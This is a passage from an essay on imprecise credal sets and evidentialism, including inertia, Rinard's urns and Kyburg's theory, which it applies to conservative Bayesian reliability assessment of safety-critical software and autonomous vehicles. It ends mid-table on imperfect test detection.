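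An inert credal set violates the first demand, since a thousand tosses leave it as wide as before. Removing members by choosing a ceiling or an α appears to violate the other two. So evidentialism has a problem either way, and inertia is not the purely evidentialist option it first appeared to be.

Proportionality also made wide credal sets attractive. Peden describes an alien coin about which a person knows almost nothing. Suppose her credence in heads is 0.5 for each toss, and one head would raise her credence in a second to 0.51. Then her credence that the first two tosses will both land heads is 0.255, and her credence that they won't is 0.745. Peden thinks this is too strong an opinion for somebody with no evidence either way. Assigning both propositions a range of [0, 1] avoids this.

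Castro and Hart's objection to a ceiling on prior weight is part of a similar dilemma for impermissivists, who think that a body of evidence allows only one attitude to each proposition. If an impermissivist includes every function that her evidence permits in her credal set, she cannot learn. If she leaves some out, she makes the kind of arbitrary choice that a wide credal set was meant to avoid.

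Bradley uses Christopher Meacham's terms to distinguish two things that an impermissivist might mean. Agent uniqueness is the claim that each person has exactly one rational credence. Permission parity is the claim that what is rational for one person is rational for everybody in the same situation. If a person's attitude to epistemic risk determines the ceiling on her priors, agent uniqueness can hold without permission parity. This answers Castro and Hart's charge of arbitrariness, provided that her attitude to risk does fix a number. It does not satisfy Peden's Exclusion, because an attitude to risk is not evidence.

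### Which came first?

An evidentialist could accept inertia everywhere. Her beliefs may then depend on whether she thought of a possibility before or after getting the relevant evidence, a problem Xu raises about growing awareness. Awareness grows, for instance, when someone who sorts her friends' politics into liberal, centrist and conservative comes across a view that fits none of them.

The example of the component from a sound or a faulty batch, which is not Xu's, can illustrate how this might happen. Anna hears that the batch may be faulty, has no evidence either way, and adopts a range of (0, 1) for "sound". The component then passes ten tests, each of which it is ten times as likely to pass if it is sound, but her range is still (0, 1). Ben watches the same ten tests before it has occurred to him that a batch could be faulty. When somebody mentions the possibility, he already has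 a record that is ten billion times as likely if the component is sound, so he might reasonably start with a range for "sound" entirely above 0.99.

Anna and Ben now have the same evidence and are aware of the same possibilities, but their beliefs are very different. Uniqueness implies that at least one of them is wrong. It would be odd to prefer Anna's belief merely because she thought of the problem earlier.

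Joyce's defender can avoid the difference by telling Ben to work out what credal set he would have had without the ten tests, and then condition that set on their results. That also gives him (0, 1). The order no longer matters, but only because neither of them can learn. The defender also needs an argument that Ben must do this. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, finds that the rational response to growing awareness is much less constrained than the response to new evidence.

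The other possible reply to Xu is to deny that order is irrelevant. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that a person should sometimes keep a belief that her earlier evidence supported, even if her later evidence no longer supports it. Otherwise she would foreseeably make her beliefs less accurate and expose herself to bets that guarantee a loss. If this is correct, a person's history can affect what she should believe now. But Schwarz's argument is about evidence that changes over time. Anna has received no evidence that Ben lacks, so the argument gives her no reason to remain at (0, 1). Xu's argument therefore succeeds against anyone who accepts that Ben may form his credence directly from the evidence.

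### Structure that a person already knows

Bradley's distinction between complete and structured ignorance provides a reply to the dilemma. He accepts inertia only for complete ignorance. In structured ignorance, a person knows something about how the data arise. That knowledge is evidence, so using it to exclude the anti-inductive priors does not go beyond the evidence.

He draws a related distinction between explicit and default invariance. An explicit invariance rests on positive knowledge, such as the geometry that connects side lengths with face areas in van Fraassen's box factory. A default invariance rests only on having no reason to treat two propositions differently. An evidentialist can readily accept explicit invariances, because they add nothing to what she knows.

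This deals well with Jakob and the curry, where there is plenty of background knowledge to draw on. It is less successful against Vallinder's general argument, which is about how an agent acquires such knowledge in the first place. If she began with every function that the weak constraints allow, no number of observed tosses would make her confident that coins have stable chances. That claim goes beyond any finite list of tosses, so her range for it would stay at (0, 1), and conditioning alone would never take her from complete to structured ignorance.

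Bradley partly anticipates this. He says that people are almost never in complete ignorance, or at least that they can always make some defeasible assumptions about structure. He concedes more with the second claim than with the first, because someone who assumes that the tosses share a chance, rather than knowing it, has taken a step that her evidence did not require. An evidentialist who counts everything a person knows as evidence, including general truths about coins, can rely on the first claim alone. She must then explain how people come to know such truths, though everyone else must explain this too.

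Structural knowledge also leaves the stubborn priors in place, so Bradley needs a further reason for excluding them.

### Rules for the whole set

Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, suggests that people have been looking for this reason in the wrong place. Joyce tried to prevent inertia with rules for individual members, which Moss calls pointwise: a credal set satisfies a pointwise rule if and only if all its members belong to some fixed class of functions. "Every member gives heads a probability of 0.5" is pointwise. "At least one member gives heads a probability of 0.5" is not, because a set can satisfy it while one of its subsets does not. Moss calls rules of this second type global.

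A rule against inertia is global too. Tosses change the probability that each beta prior gives to heads, but they leave the range across the set of all beta priors unchanged, so checking the priors one at a time won't reveal the fault. Vallinder showed in his Theorem 1 that Joyce's pointwise restrictions fail, and he took the problem to be unsolved. Moss replies that Vallinder was wrong to assume that a ban on inertia must follow from some more basic rule. Precise Bayesians defend regularity by saying that rational people keep an open mind, without deriving it from anything more basic. The philosopher David Lewis objected to absolute certainty because it amounts to a resolve never to change one's mind. Moss applies the same thought to suspended judgement, saying that a rational person should be able to both lose and gain confidence in a proposition.

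This is a good answer to the charge that a ban on inertia is ad hoc. It also fits evidentialism better than one might expect, because an evidentialist who cares about Proportionality should want her beliefs to respond to a thousand tosses. It does not forbid wide ranges as such. Bradley's credal set with a ceiling of 2, for example, begins at (0, 1) and passes the test because its range narrows.

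However, the rule does not determine which members to exclude. Credal sets with ceilings of 2, 100 and a trillion all satisfy it, since for each of them some record would narrow the range. With a ceiling of a trillion, halving the range's width would take a record of about a trillion tosses. There is no highest ceiling that permits learning, because every finite ceiling permits it and removing the ceiling prevents it. An evidentialist therefore cannot stay as close as possible to her principles by choosing the highest one. Moss's paper establishes that an evidentialist may have to exclude something, but leaves the choice of what to exclude to her. Moss's purpose is defensive, and the paper does not claim to show that imprecise credences are ever required or even permissible.

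### The two urns

Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that we should exclude some values whether or not they obstruct learning. In her example, Candace is certain that an urn called GREEN contains only green marbles, but she knows nothing about the colours in a second urn, MYSTERY. Someone will draw a marble at random from each. She should clearly be more confident of getting green from GREEN than from MYSTERY. Every member of her credal set must then assign a higher probability to green from GREEN, so no member can assign probability 1 to green from MYSTERY. This rules out the closed range [0, 1] for green from MYSTERY.

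That comparison does not rule out the open range (0, 1), so Rinard adds another urn. It holds a million marbles, and Candace knows that exactly one is white and the rest are green. Her credence in drawing green from it should be 0.999999. She should still be more confident of this than of drawing green from MYSTERY. But (0, 1) contains values above 0.999999, so it cannot be her range for MYSTERY either.

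A committed evidentialist can resist the second comparison. For all Candace knows, every marble in MYSTERY is green, which would make MYSTERY the better urn. She might therefore refuse to say which urn is more likely to yield a green marble. This is consistent, but very few people would be undecided if they had to bet on drawing green from one of the two urns.

Rinard also considers why anyone would want the whole interval. One motive is that without evidence there should be no constraints. Rinard replies that the proper response to having no evidence is to be far from certain, which is itself a constraint. Another motive is that MYSTERY's chance of producing green could be anything, so leaving out a value might seem to rule out a chance. It need not, because Candace can drop every member that gives green a probability of 0.999999 while her remaining members all treat that chance as possible.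 Likewise, a ceiling on prior weight rules out no chance of heads, because every remaining prior spreads some probability over all the chances.

The comparison does not show which endpoints are right. Peden objects that the evidence cannot determine how far from 0 and 1 the range should stop, which threatens Uniqueness. Rinard recognises the problem and suggests reading intervals more modestly. Saying that Candace's credence is in [0.00001, 0.99999] would then mean only that no number outside the interval is her credence, not that every number inside has the same status. Several intervals could describe her credence accurately, some more specifically than others.

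For a choice between two hypotheses, the exact endpoint matters little. Rinard describes an urn whose marbles are either all green or one-tenth green, so each green marble drawn (and put back) multiplies the odds on "all green" by ten. A member that starts at 0.00001 reaches 0.91 after six green marbles, and making the lower limit ten times smaller requires only one more. With a starting range of (0, 1), even four billion green marbles would leave the range unchanged. The exact ceiling on prior weight matters much more, since a ceiling ten times higher requires ten times as many tosses to produce the same width. For a coin or an urn whose chance could be anything, limiting the starting range does not restore learning at all, as Joyce's restrictions showed.

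Peden's second objection does not work as stated. He says that if a person's range for each toss of the alien coin stops short of 1, she must give a very low probability to a long enough run of heads, despite having no evidence against it. This is true of any member of her credal set on which the tosses are independent. If such a member gives heads a probability of 0.99 on each toss, it gives a thousand heads in a row a probability of about 0.00004. But another member can assign 0.99 to the coin always landing heads and 0.01 to it always landing tails. That member also gives heads 0.99 on each toss, but it gives the whole run 0.99 as well. Peden's example allows such members because it does not assume that the tosses are independent.

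### Simplicity and rational priors

Another suggestion is that general principles of good reasoning, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, can exclude members without any arbitrary choice. Suppose every member must give a probability of at least one in a million to the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair, but may otherwise have any distribution over the coin's chance of heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss would range from about 0.43 to 0.57 across the members. Those that initially favoured a chance of 0.99 would now give nearly all their probability to the fair-coin hypothesis, because the record is far more probable if the coin is fair.

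This works because the simple hypothesis happened to fit. If the coin had landed heads 731 times, the evidence would not have moved a member that favoured 0.6 towards one half, and the range would have stayed wide. To narrow it, the rule would have to protect many more hypotheses, each with a smaller minimum. Somebody would have to rank them by simplicity, and such rankings depend on the language used to state the hypotheses, much as the principle of indifference depended on the list of colours. A preference for simplicity may well be rational, but it still requires choosing a number.

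Vallinder considers a blunter reply that needs no principle for ruling out stubborn priors. On this view, there are simply facts about which prior credal sets are rational, and no evidence can explain them, because priors come before all evidence. A person's evidence then supports whatever credal set results from conditioning a rational prior set on that evidence.

Vallinder responds that people who share Joyce's outlook are unlikely to welcome excluding some prior sets, since this resembles the objective Bayesianism that Joyce attacked. Vallinder adds that even those who welcome exclusion should show that none of the prior sets they call rational leads to widespread inertia. Bradley's ceiling does this for coins and marbles, but nobody has done it for everything a person might want to learn about.

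The first response is weaker than it looks. Vallinder's own argument allows evidentialists to use the principal principle, a standard for judging what evidence shows, and no observation supports that principle either. If prior credal sets represent such standards, as he says they do, then excluding a stubborn prior can be a view about how much a thousand tosses should count, and need not be a claim about the coin that goes beyond the evidence. An evidentialist needs some view about this, and including every stubborn prior amounts to the view that a thousand tosses should never be enough to narrow her range. But she lacks a standard that favours a ceiling of 10 over a ceiling of 100.

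Vallinder himself suggests dropping the word "every" from the first assumption, so that a credal set could contain only functions compatible with the evidence but would not have to contain all of them. Precise Bayesians would then be at fault for going far beyond their evidence when they could have gone only slightly beyond it. He thinks that any view that avoids inertia must go beyond the evidence to some extent, and that how far to go is partly a matter of taste. An imprecise Bayesian who accepts this can no longer fault a precise one simply for going beyond the evidence, because both do.

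### Giving up conditioning

Peden proposes to keep evidentialism and abandon the fourth assumption. He thinks Imprecise Bayesians are cautious both in where they start, since they admit every possible chance, and in how they update, since their rule lets only a logical contradiction eliminate an extreme chance. Henry Kyburg developed a theory with an equally cautious starting point but a bolder updating rule.

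In Kyburg's theory, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. There are no priors and no sets of functions. If all one knows about a bird is that it is a swan, and that between 90% and 95% of swans are white, the probability that it is white is the interval [0.9, 0.95]. Since everything belongs to many classes, Kyburg needs rules for choosing among them. Peden describes three:

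- **Richness** prefers statistics that take more of the relevant set-up into account, such as how somebody chose between two piles of cards as well as what the piles contain.
- **Specificity** prefers statistics about a narrower class. If the bird is an Australian swan, and at most 5% of those are white, the figure for swans in general no longer counts.
- **Precision** prefers a narrower interval to a wider one that contains it.

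The first two rules apply only when the intervals conflict, meaning that neither contains the other.

The third rule, Precision, prevents inertia. Suppose someone is about to draw a card from a Tarot deck and knows nothing about its contents. Her probability of drawing a Fool is [0, 1]. A reliable friend then tells her that 90% of the cards are Fools. The new interval, [0.9, 0.9], lies inside the old one, so it replaces the old one under Precision. An Imprecise Bayesian could reach the same figure by assuming that the draw is random, but she has no evidence for that. Kyburg's theory does not require the assumption. If she later learns that the dealer avoids Fools, she uses that better information instead.

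For a coin, she first has to infer a statistic from the tosses. Kyburg lets her provisionally accept that a frequency lies in a certain interval if the method that produced the interval is reliable enough. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.469 to 0.531. If she accepts it and knows nothing else relevant, that is her new range for heads on the next toss. Since this approach uses no priors, the range can't stay wide because of priors that barely respond to evidence.

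The theory satisfies Peden's demands once an agent's total evidence is fixed, but deciding what belongs in that evidence also involves choices. The agent accepts a statistic only if its probability exceeds some level, and Peden allows the context to set that level. Two people who have watched the same tosses may therefore accept different intervals. Peden can say that they no longer have the same total evidence, since it now includes what each has accepted. That technically preserves Uniqueness, but the level of acceptance has much the same role as Bradley's ceiling or the alpha-cut's α. Kyburg also has to restrict which classes count. If "statements on a list of ten, exactly one of which is true" were a permitted class, each statement would get a probability of 1/10, which would reintroduce the principle of indifference.

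Abandoning conditioning also has drawbacks. Kyburg's probabilities sometimes fit no single probability function as evidence comes in, so a person cannot work out her future betting odds from her present conditional probabilities and has to reconsider her whole body of evidence each time it grows. There are also arguments that conditioning makes credences more accurate, most of which appeared too late for Kyburg to answer. Peden concedes that these would undermine Kyburg's method of updating if someone successfully extended them to imprecise credences. He recommends that even convinced followers of Kyburg sometimes use memberwise conditioning as a convenient approximation.

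## What does a record without failures show about a system's safety?

Suppose a system completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. Suppose also that the trials represent the conditions in which people will use the system, and that the tester would have noticed any failure. The table compares the upper probability of failure on the next trial under four of the treatments described so far.

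| Credal set and update rule | Before the trials | After 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| All beta priors | 1 | 1 |
| Beta priors with means of at most 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Beta priors with weights of at most 2 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| All beta priors, alpha-cut with α = 0.05 | 1 | 0.0030 |

Capping the means only lowers the value at which the range is stuck. In the last two rows, the upper probabilities after n successes are 2/(n + 2) and 1 − α^(1/n). Both shrink about tenfold when n grows tenfold, so the alpha-cut narrows the range much faster for a record without failures than it did for a coin that landed heads half the time.

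### The classical bound

The alpha-cut's figure is also the classical 95% upper confidence bound. If the chance of failure is x, the probability of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − x)^1000. The classical bound is the value of x that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003. Some priors in the set assign a probability close to 1 to the system never failing, so the highest probability in the set for a clean record is 1, and the alpha-cut's threshold, which is 5% of that, is also 5%. For any α, the alpha-cut's figure likewise matches the classical upper bound at confidence level 1 − α.

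The classical bound and the alpha-cut's upper probability are equal only while there are no failures. After one failure in 1,000 trials, the classical bound is about 0.0047 and the upper probability is about 0.0057.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain what 95% classical confidence means. If the chance of failure were above the bound, the system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. This measures how severe the test was, not how probable it is that the system is safe. Suppose nine in ten systems of a certain kind fail once in 300 trials on average and the rest never fail. After 1,000 successes, a system of this kind still has about a 24% probability of being one that can fail, with a failure rate above the classical bound.

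A uniform prior gives 95% credence to almost the same bound as the classical method, and the difference amounts to one trial. Someone assessing a real system usually knows something relevant before testing, but rarely enough to justify a single complete prior.

### Taking the worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for assessors in this position. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed it with nuclear safety software in mind in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011). An assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, such as 90% confidence that the chance of failure is below 1 in 2,000. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. She conditions all of them on the test results, then relies on the most pessimistic result.

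In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) call this collection of priors a credal set. Each prior in the set is conditioned on the evidence separately, so any learning has to come from the beliefs that define the set. The worst prior often puts all its probability on two or three exact values. Salako and Muhammad stress that this prior does not represent the assessor's beliefs, which are only those she stated at the start.

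Bishop and colleagues took their main example from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of the stronger claim, they could treat the weaker one as certain.

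This reasoning requires the assessor to be very confident before any testing. Suppose she assigns probability x to the chance of failure being above y. The worst prior then puts probability x on certain failure and the rest on a chance of y, so the expected chance of failure is x + y − xy. To bring this down to 1 in 1,000 when y is 1 in 10,000, she would have to be 99.91% confident that the chance of failure is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

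Successful tests can lower her upper probability of failure, but only to a limit. If she is 90% confident that the chance of failure is below 0.0005, her upper probability of failure on the next demand starts at about 0.1. It falls to 0.0013 after 50 successes and 0.00054 after 1,000. Some inertia remains, because one of the priors that fit her belief puts the whole 90% at 0.0005, so her upper probability can never fall below that value.

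### A floor on fault-freeness

Bishop and colleagues remove this limit by allowing that the system may have no faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define such "perfection" as never failing in a specific operating environment (*Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*). Suppose the assessor can defend only the claim that the system is fault-free with probability at least 0.9. The worst prior then puts the other 0.1 on whichever failure rate makes the next failure most probable.

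Before testing, the worst place is certain failure, which gives an upper probability of 0.1. After n successes, a prior that put the 0.1 on a failure chance of q gives the next failure a probability of

0.1 · q · (1 − q)^n / (0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − q)^n).

The table shows what happens after 1,000 successes for several values of q.

| Failure chance q, if the system is faulty | Probability of 1,000 successes, if faulty | Probability that it is faulty, afterwards | Probability that the next trial fails |
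|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.000005 | 0.00000005 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.039 | 0.000039 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.091 | 0.000009 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.000001 |

If q is large, the successes make it almost certain that the system is not faulty. If q is very small, the system may well be faulty but will seldom fail. The worst value of q is just above 0.001, which gives an upper probability of failure of about 0.000039, or 4 in 100,000.

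This works without any limit on prior weight. Even the beta prior that still made a failure likely after a thousand successes can account for at most the tenth of a member's probability assigned to the system being faulty. That prior gave the record such a low probability that conditioning moves almost all of the tenth to the fault-free hypothesis. Every member now assigns some probability to a safe hypothesis and some to unsafe ones, so the evidence can shift probability between them.

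The floor can be lower than 0.9. The next table gives the upper probability of failure on the next trial for other floors.

| Minimum probability of fault-freeness | Before testing | After 1,000 successes | After 10,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.000004 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

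With a floor of 0.01, the result after 1,000 successes is close to the alpha-cut result. Lowering the floor to one in a million raises the upper probability only about fourfold. The exact floor matters much less than the ceiling on prior weight, so two assessors who disagree widely about the floor can reach fairly similar conclusions, as long as neither sets it at zero.

### The next trial and the next hundred thousand

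A prior that is worst for one question may not be worst for another. With a floor of 0.9 and 1,000 successes, the upper probability of at least one future failure depends heavily on how many more trials there will be.

| Future trials | Upper probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.073 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 |
| No limit | 0.1 |

Before testing, the highest probability of failure across the set of priors was 0.1, both for the next trial and for a long working life. After 1,000 successes, it is very low for the next trial but still close to 0.1 for a long working life. One prior in the set gives a probability of 0.9 to the system being fault-free and 0.1 to its having a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per trial. Because 1,000 successes are almost certain even if the system has that fault, they leave the probability that it is fault-free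 at about 0.9.

Bishop and colleagues report a higher probability, 0.962, that the system is fault-free after the same record. They calculate it from the prior that is worst for the next trial and warn that such a prior will not generally be conservative for other measures. Using this prior to predict the next 10,000 trials would give a 0.038 probability of a failure, about half the correct upper value. Zhao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind always lead to too much optimism.

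A single failure has a much larger effect, because it rules out the fault-free hypothesis. If the assessor has stated no other belief, the members of her set can put their remaining probability on any chance of failure above zero, and her upper probability returns to 1. Salako and Muhammad argue that this is not too cautious, since nothing she has said excludes a very unreliable system. To learn from a record that includes failures, she also needs evidence that the system is very reliable even if it is imperfect.

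They show how much such beliefs matter by comparing a uniform prior with a credal set. Priors in the set agree with the uniform prior on the probability that the chance of failure is below one in a million, and on the probability that it is between one in a million and one in 10,000. Otherwise they can differ freely. Reaching a 99% probability that the system will handle its next 46 demands takes 4,602 successes in a row under the uniform prior and 46,861 under the worst prior in the set. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The uniform prior's smaller totals depend on details that the assessor may have no reason to believe.

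All these figures assume independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can make a significant difference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives worst-case priors for trials that may influence one another, which depend partly on whether any failures were consecutive. If the set also includes priors that put weight on a long run of successes followed by a failure, a floor of 0.9 still keeps the upper probability at 0.1, but no number of successes will lower it further.

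### What could justify the floor?

A floor of 0.9 excludes every prior that assigns a lower probability to the system being free of faults, so an evidentialist will want to know what supports the number. A floor has one advantage over a ceiling on prior weight, because an assessor can look for evidence about it in the system itself, which might include analyses of the code, successful use elsewhere, and the quality of the development process.

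Bishop and colleagues think experts will find it easier to defend a belief in perfection than a belief in some tiny failure rate. An expert might say that the designers may have got a system completely right because its job and design are simple and it has passed a formal check of its correctness. It is harder to explain why a system that is too complex to be perfect should fail less than once in ten million demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that good engineering practice is evidence of perfection, because it aims to avoid and remove faults. Such practice does not directly support any particular failure rate above zero.

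This explains why a floor might be reasonable, but not how high it should be. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that engineers had "proved" free of safety faults in the same way, and finding what fraction turned out to be free of them after long use. The assessor should then lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. Someone who began in ignorance should assign its next project a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). A probability of 0.9 therefore requires 8 past successes, and 0.99 requires 98. This calculation assumes that the new project is like the old ones and that someone knows the old ones succeeded. They found no convincing measure of similarity between software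 projects. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Their formula also relies on a uniform prior for the method's chance of success. If an assessor included every beta prior for that chance, her lower probability that the next project succeeds would be 0, however many had succeeded before. If she capped the prior weight at 2, her lower probability would be n/(n + 2), and she would need 18 successful projects to reach 0.9. Past projects can therefore support a floor only if she has already excluded some priors that respond very slowly to evidence. This is a serious difficulty for an evidentialist who refuses to exclude any prior, but less so for everyone else, since even a low floor allows a good deal of learning.

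Proof has limits too. A proof can contain human or software errors, and even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system or its surroundings. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed.

A floor is harder to defend for software that uses machine learning, because engineers lack ways to prove that its design is correct, as Zhao and colleagues note. For autonomous vehicles, they suggest basing prior confidence on simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. These might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify them by conventional methods.

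### How much testing would be enough?

Some safety requirements are so strict that no practical amount of testing can show that a system meets them. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

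By one calculation, someone who starts with no opinion and sees a period without failures should expect an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, about 114,000 years for a single system. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. Someone who sees an even chance of a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing must essentially have believed it before the test.

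In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

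The treatments compared above differ in how much testing they require for a system allowed one failure in a billion hours, counting each hour as a trial. To bring the upper probability of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, an assessor needs about 2 billion failure-free hours with a ceiling of 2 on prior weight, 3 billion with the alpha-cut, or 39 million with a floor of 0.9 on fault-freeness. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the tests would take about 23 years with the ceiling, 34 years with the alpha-cut, and less than six months with the floor. The shorter time depends entirely on the evidence for the floor, so she should be at least as careful about that evidence as about the tests.

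By 2011, faster computers had made it possible to run far more tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini saw other doubts becoming more important, such as whether the test equipment could be trusted. They also rejected the idea that their 1993 paper had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the other evidence available.

### Autonomous vehicles

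Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference to a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per hundred million miles. RAND calculated that testers would have to drive an autonomous vehicle 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% classical confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The calculation uses the same formula as for the 1,000 trials, with each mile as a trial, so an alpha-cut at 0.05 gives the same distance.

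The conservative calculation starts from an assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the vehicle meets the engineers' target of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. If she is 90% confident, she needs 69 million miles without a failure to become 95% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. If she is 10% confident, she needs 476 million.

Under the worst prior here, the vehicle either exactly meets the target or is very slightly worse than a human driver. To reach 95% confidence that it meets the target, the odds must rise to 19 to 1. That is a little more than double odds of 9 to 1, but 171 times odds of 1 to 9. An assessor who starts at even odds needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as in RAND's calculation. The conservative method therefore reduces the driving needed only for an assessor who already thinks the vehicle probably meets the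 target. She can also never use it to conclude that the vehicle is safer than the target, however far it drives.

Demonstrating safety takes many more miles when the measure is fatal accidents. RAND calculated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that a vehicle's fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. About 43 fatalities would be expected over that distance at that lower rate. With 43 fatalities and 90% prior confidence, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

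Manufacturers also keep changing their software, so the vehicle on sale may differ from the one they tested. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and an assessor is 99% confident that a new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million more miles. If she is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that her strong prior confidence was about the old version, and she has only a weaker belief connecting the new version to it.

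Beyond a certain point, the longer the old version has driven without failures, the farther the new version must drive to show that it meets the required standard. In the worst case, the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses that standard. The old version's failure-free miles support this possibility over those in which both versions are merely good, and only tests of the new version can count against it.

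*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes further work on vehicles that change, including ways to use an earlier version's record when its replacement has little data. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal by Bishop and others to deploy vehicles in stages. Each stage limits the risk to a fixed period of driving, and safe operation in one stage supports a stronger conservative prediction for the next. Staging suits a model with a floor on the probability of fault-freeness, because a clean record then lowers the upper probability of failure much more for the near future than for a vehicle's whole life.

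## When can tests not rule out the worst case?

Real tests miss some failures. A test might check that a program returned an answer without checking that the answer was right, or a monitor might miss one harmful step in a long record. Let d be the probability that a test detects a failure when one occurs, and suppose that tests never flag a successful run. A system that fails with chance x then passes each test with probability 1 − dx, because it passes whenever it works or its failure goes undetected.

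With perfect detection (d = 1), a ceiling of 2 on prior weight brought the upper probability of failure down to 0.002 after 1,000 successes. If d is even slightly below 1, the same ceiling leaves the upper probability at 1 after any number of passes. This follows from a theorem in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009).

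### Imperfect tests and near-ignorance

The theorem concerns quantities that nobody can observe directly. A doctor, for example, sees a test result, not the illness itself. Suppose a near-ignorance prior gives such a quantity an upper expected value equal to its highest possible value. If the evidence has positive probability at the points where the quantity is highest, and the likelihood is continuous near them, conditioning on the evidence does not change the upper expected value.

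The worst case for a system under test is a failure chance of x = 1. If detection is perfect, such a system cannot pass a test. If each failure is detected with probability d = 0.99, it passes 1,000 tests in a row with probability 1 in 10^2000. As in Cattaneo's example of misreported trials, some priors are extreme enough to outweigh even this evidence. After those 1,000 passes, a beta prior with weight 2 and a mean of 1 − 10^−2000 still makes failure on the next run practically certain.

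The size of the error rate makes no difference, as long as it is positive. Suppose 1,000 people from a large population test negative for a disease, and each result has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. A precise Bayesian with a uniform prior for the proportion of ill people can ignore the errors, since her credence that the next person is ill is about 0.001 with or without them. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s equal to 2 gives a range from 0 to 0.002 if the tests are error-free, but the whole interval (0, 1) with this error rate. Piatti and colleagues conclude that one should judge the size of an error rate relative to the weakness of the prior beliefs.

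They also give exact conditions for learning with this model. The upper probability of failure falls below 1 only after a result that a failing run could never produce, and the lower probability rises above 0 only after a result that only a failing run could produce. If there are no false alarms, a single reported failure raises the lower probability, but no pass can reduce the upper one.

People who use the model in practice usually ignore the errors and treat the reported results as the real ones. Piatti and colleagues accept that this has produced useful results but find it hard to justify, and they leave the conflict unresolved. Simply correcting for the errors afterwards does not work. After 1,000 passes, the upper probability that the next test reports a failure is about 0.002. If d is 0.001, dividing by d to recover the probability of a real failure gives about 2, but a probability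 cannot exceed 1.

The priors that cause this trouble are light, so lowering the ceiling does not remove them. Piatti and colleagues suggest excluding every prior that is within some minimum distance of certainty, and report that this restored learning in preliminary experiments. Their main worry is that they have no justification for the restriction.

In this setting, capping only the weights or only the means does not restore learning, but a short calculation, which is not theirs, shows that capping both does. With weights of at most 2, means of at most 0.9 and d = 0.9, the upper probability after 1,000 passes is about 0.002. Raising the cap on the means to 0.999999 hardly changes this, so the assessor does not have to defend an exact cap. But if d is 0.001, the passes barely change any of these priors, and the upper probability stays close to whatever cap she chose.

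### What a pass is worth under the alpha-cut

The alpha-cut removes the troublesome priors without a separate rule, because they predicted the passes very badly. Suppose the credal set contains every distribution over the chance of failure. The likelihood of n passes is (1 − dx)^n, which is highest, at 1, when x is 0. By the same proof as for the coin, the upper probability of failure after the cut is the largest x whose likelihood is at least α:

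(1 − α^(1/n)) / d,

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the results for an α of 0.05.

| Detection probability d | After 1,000 passes | After 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
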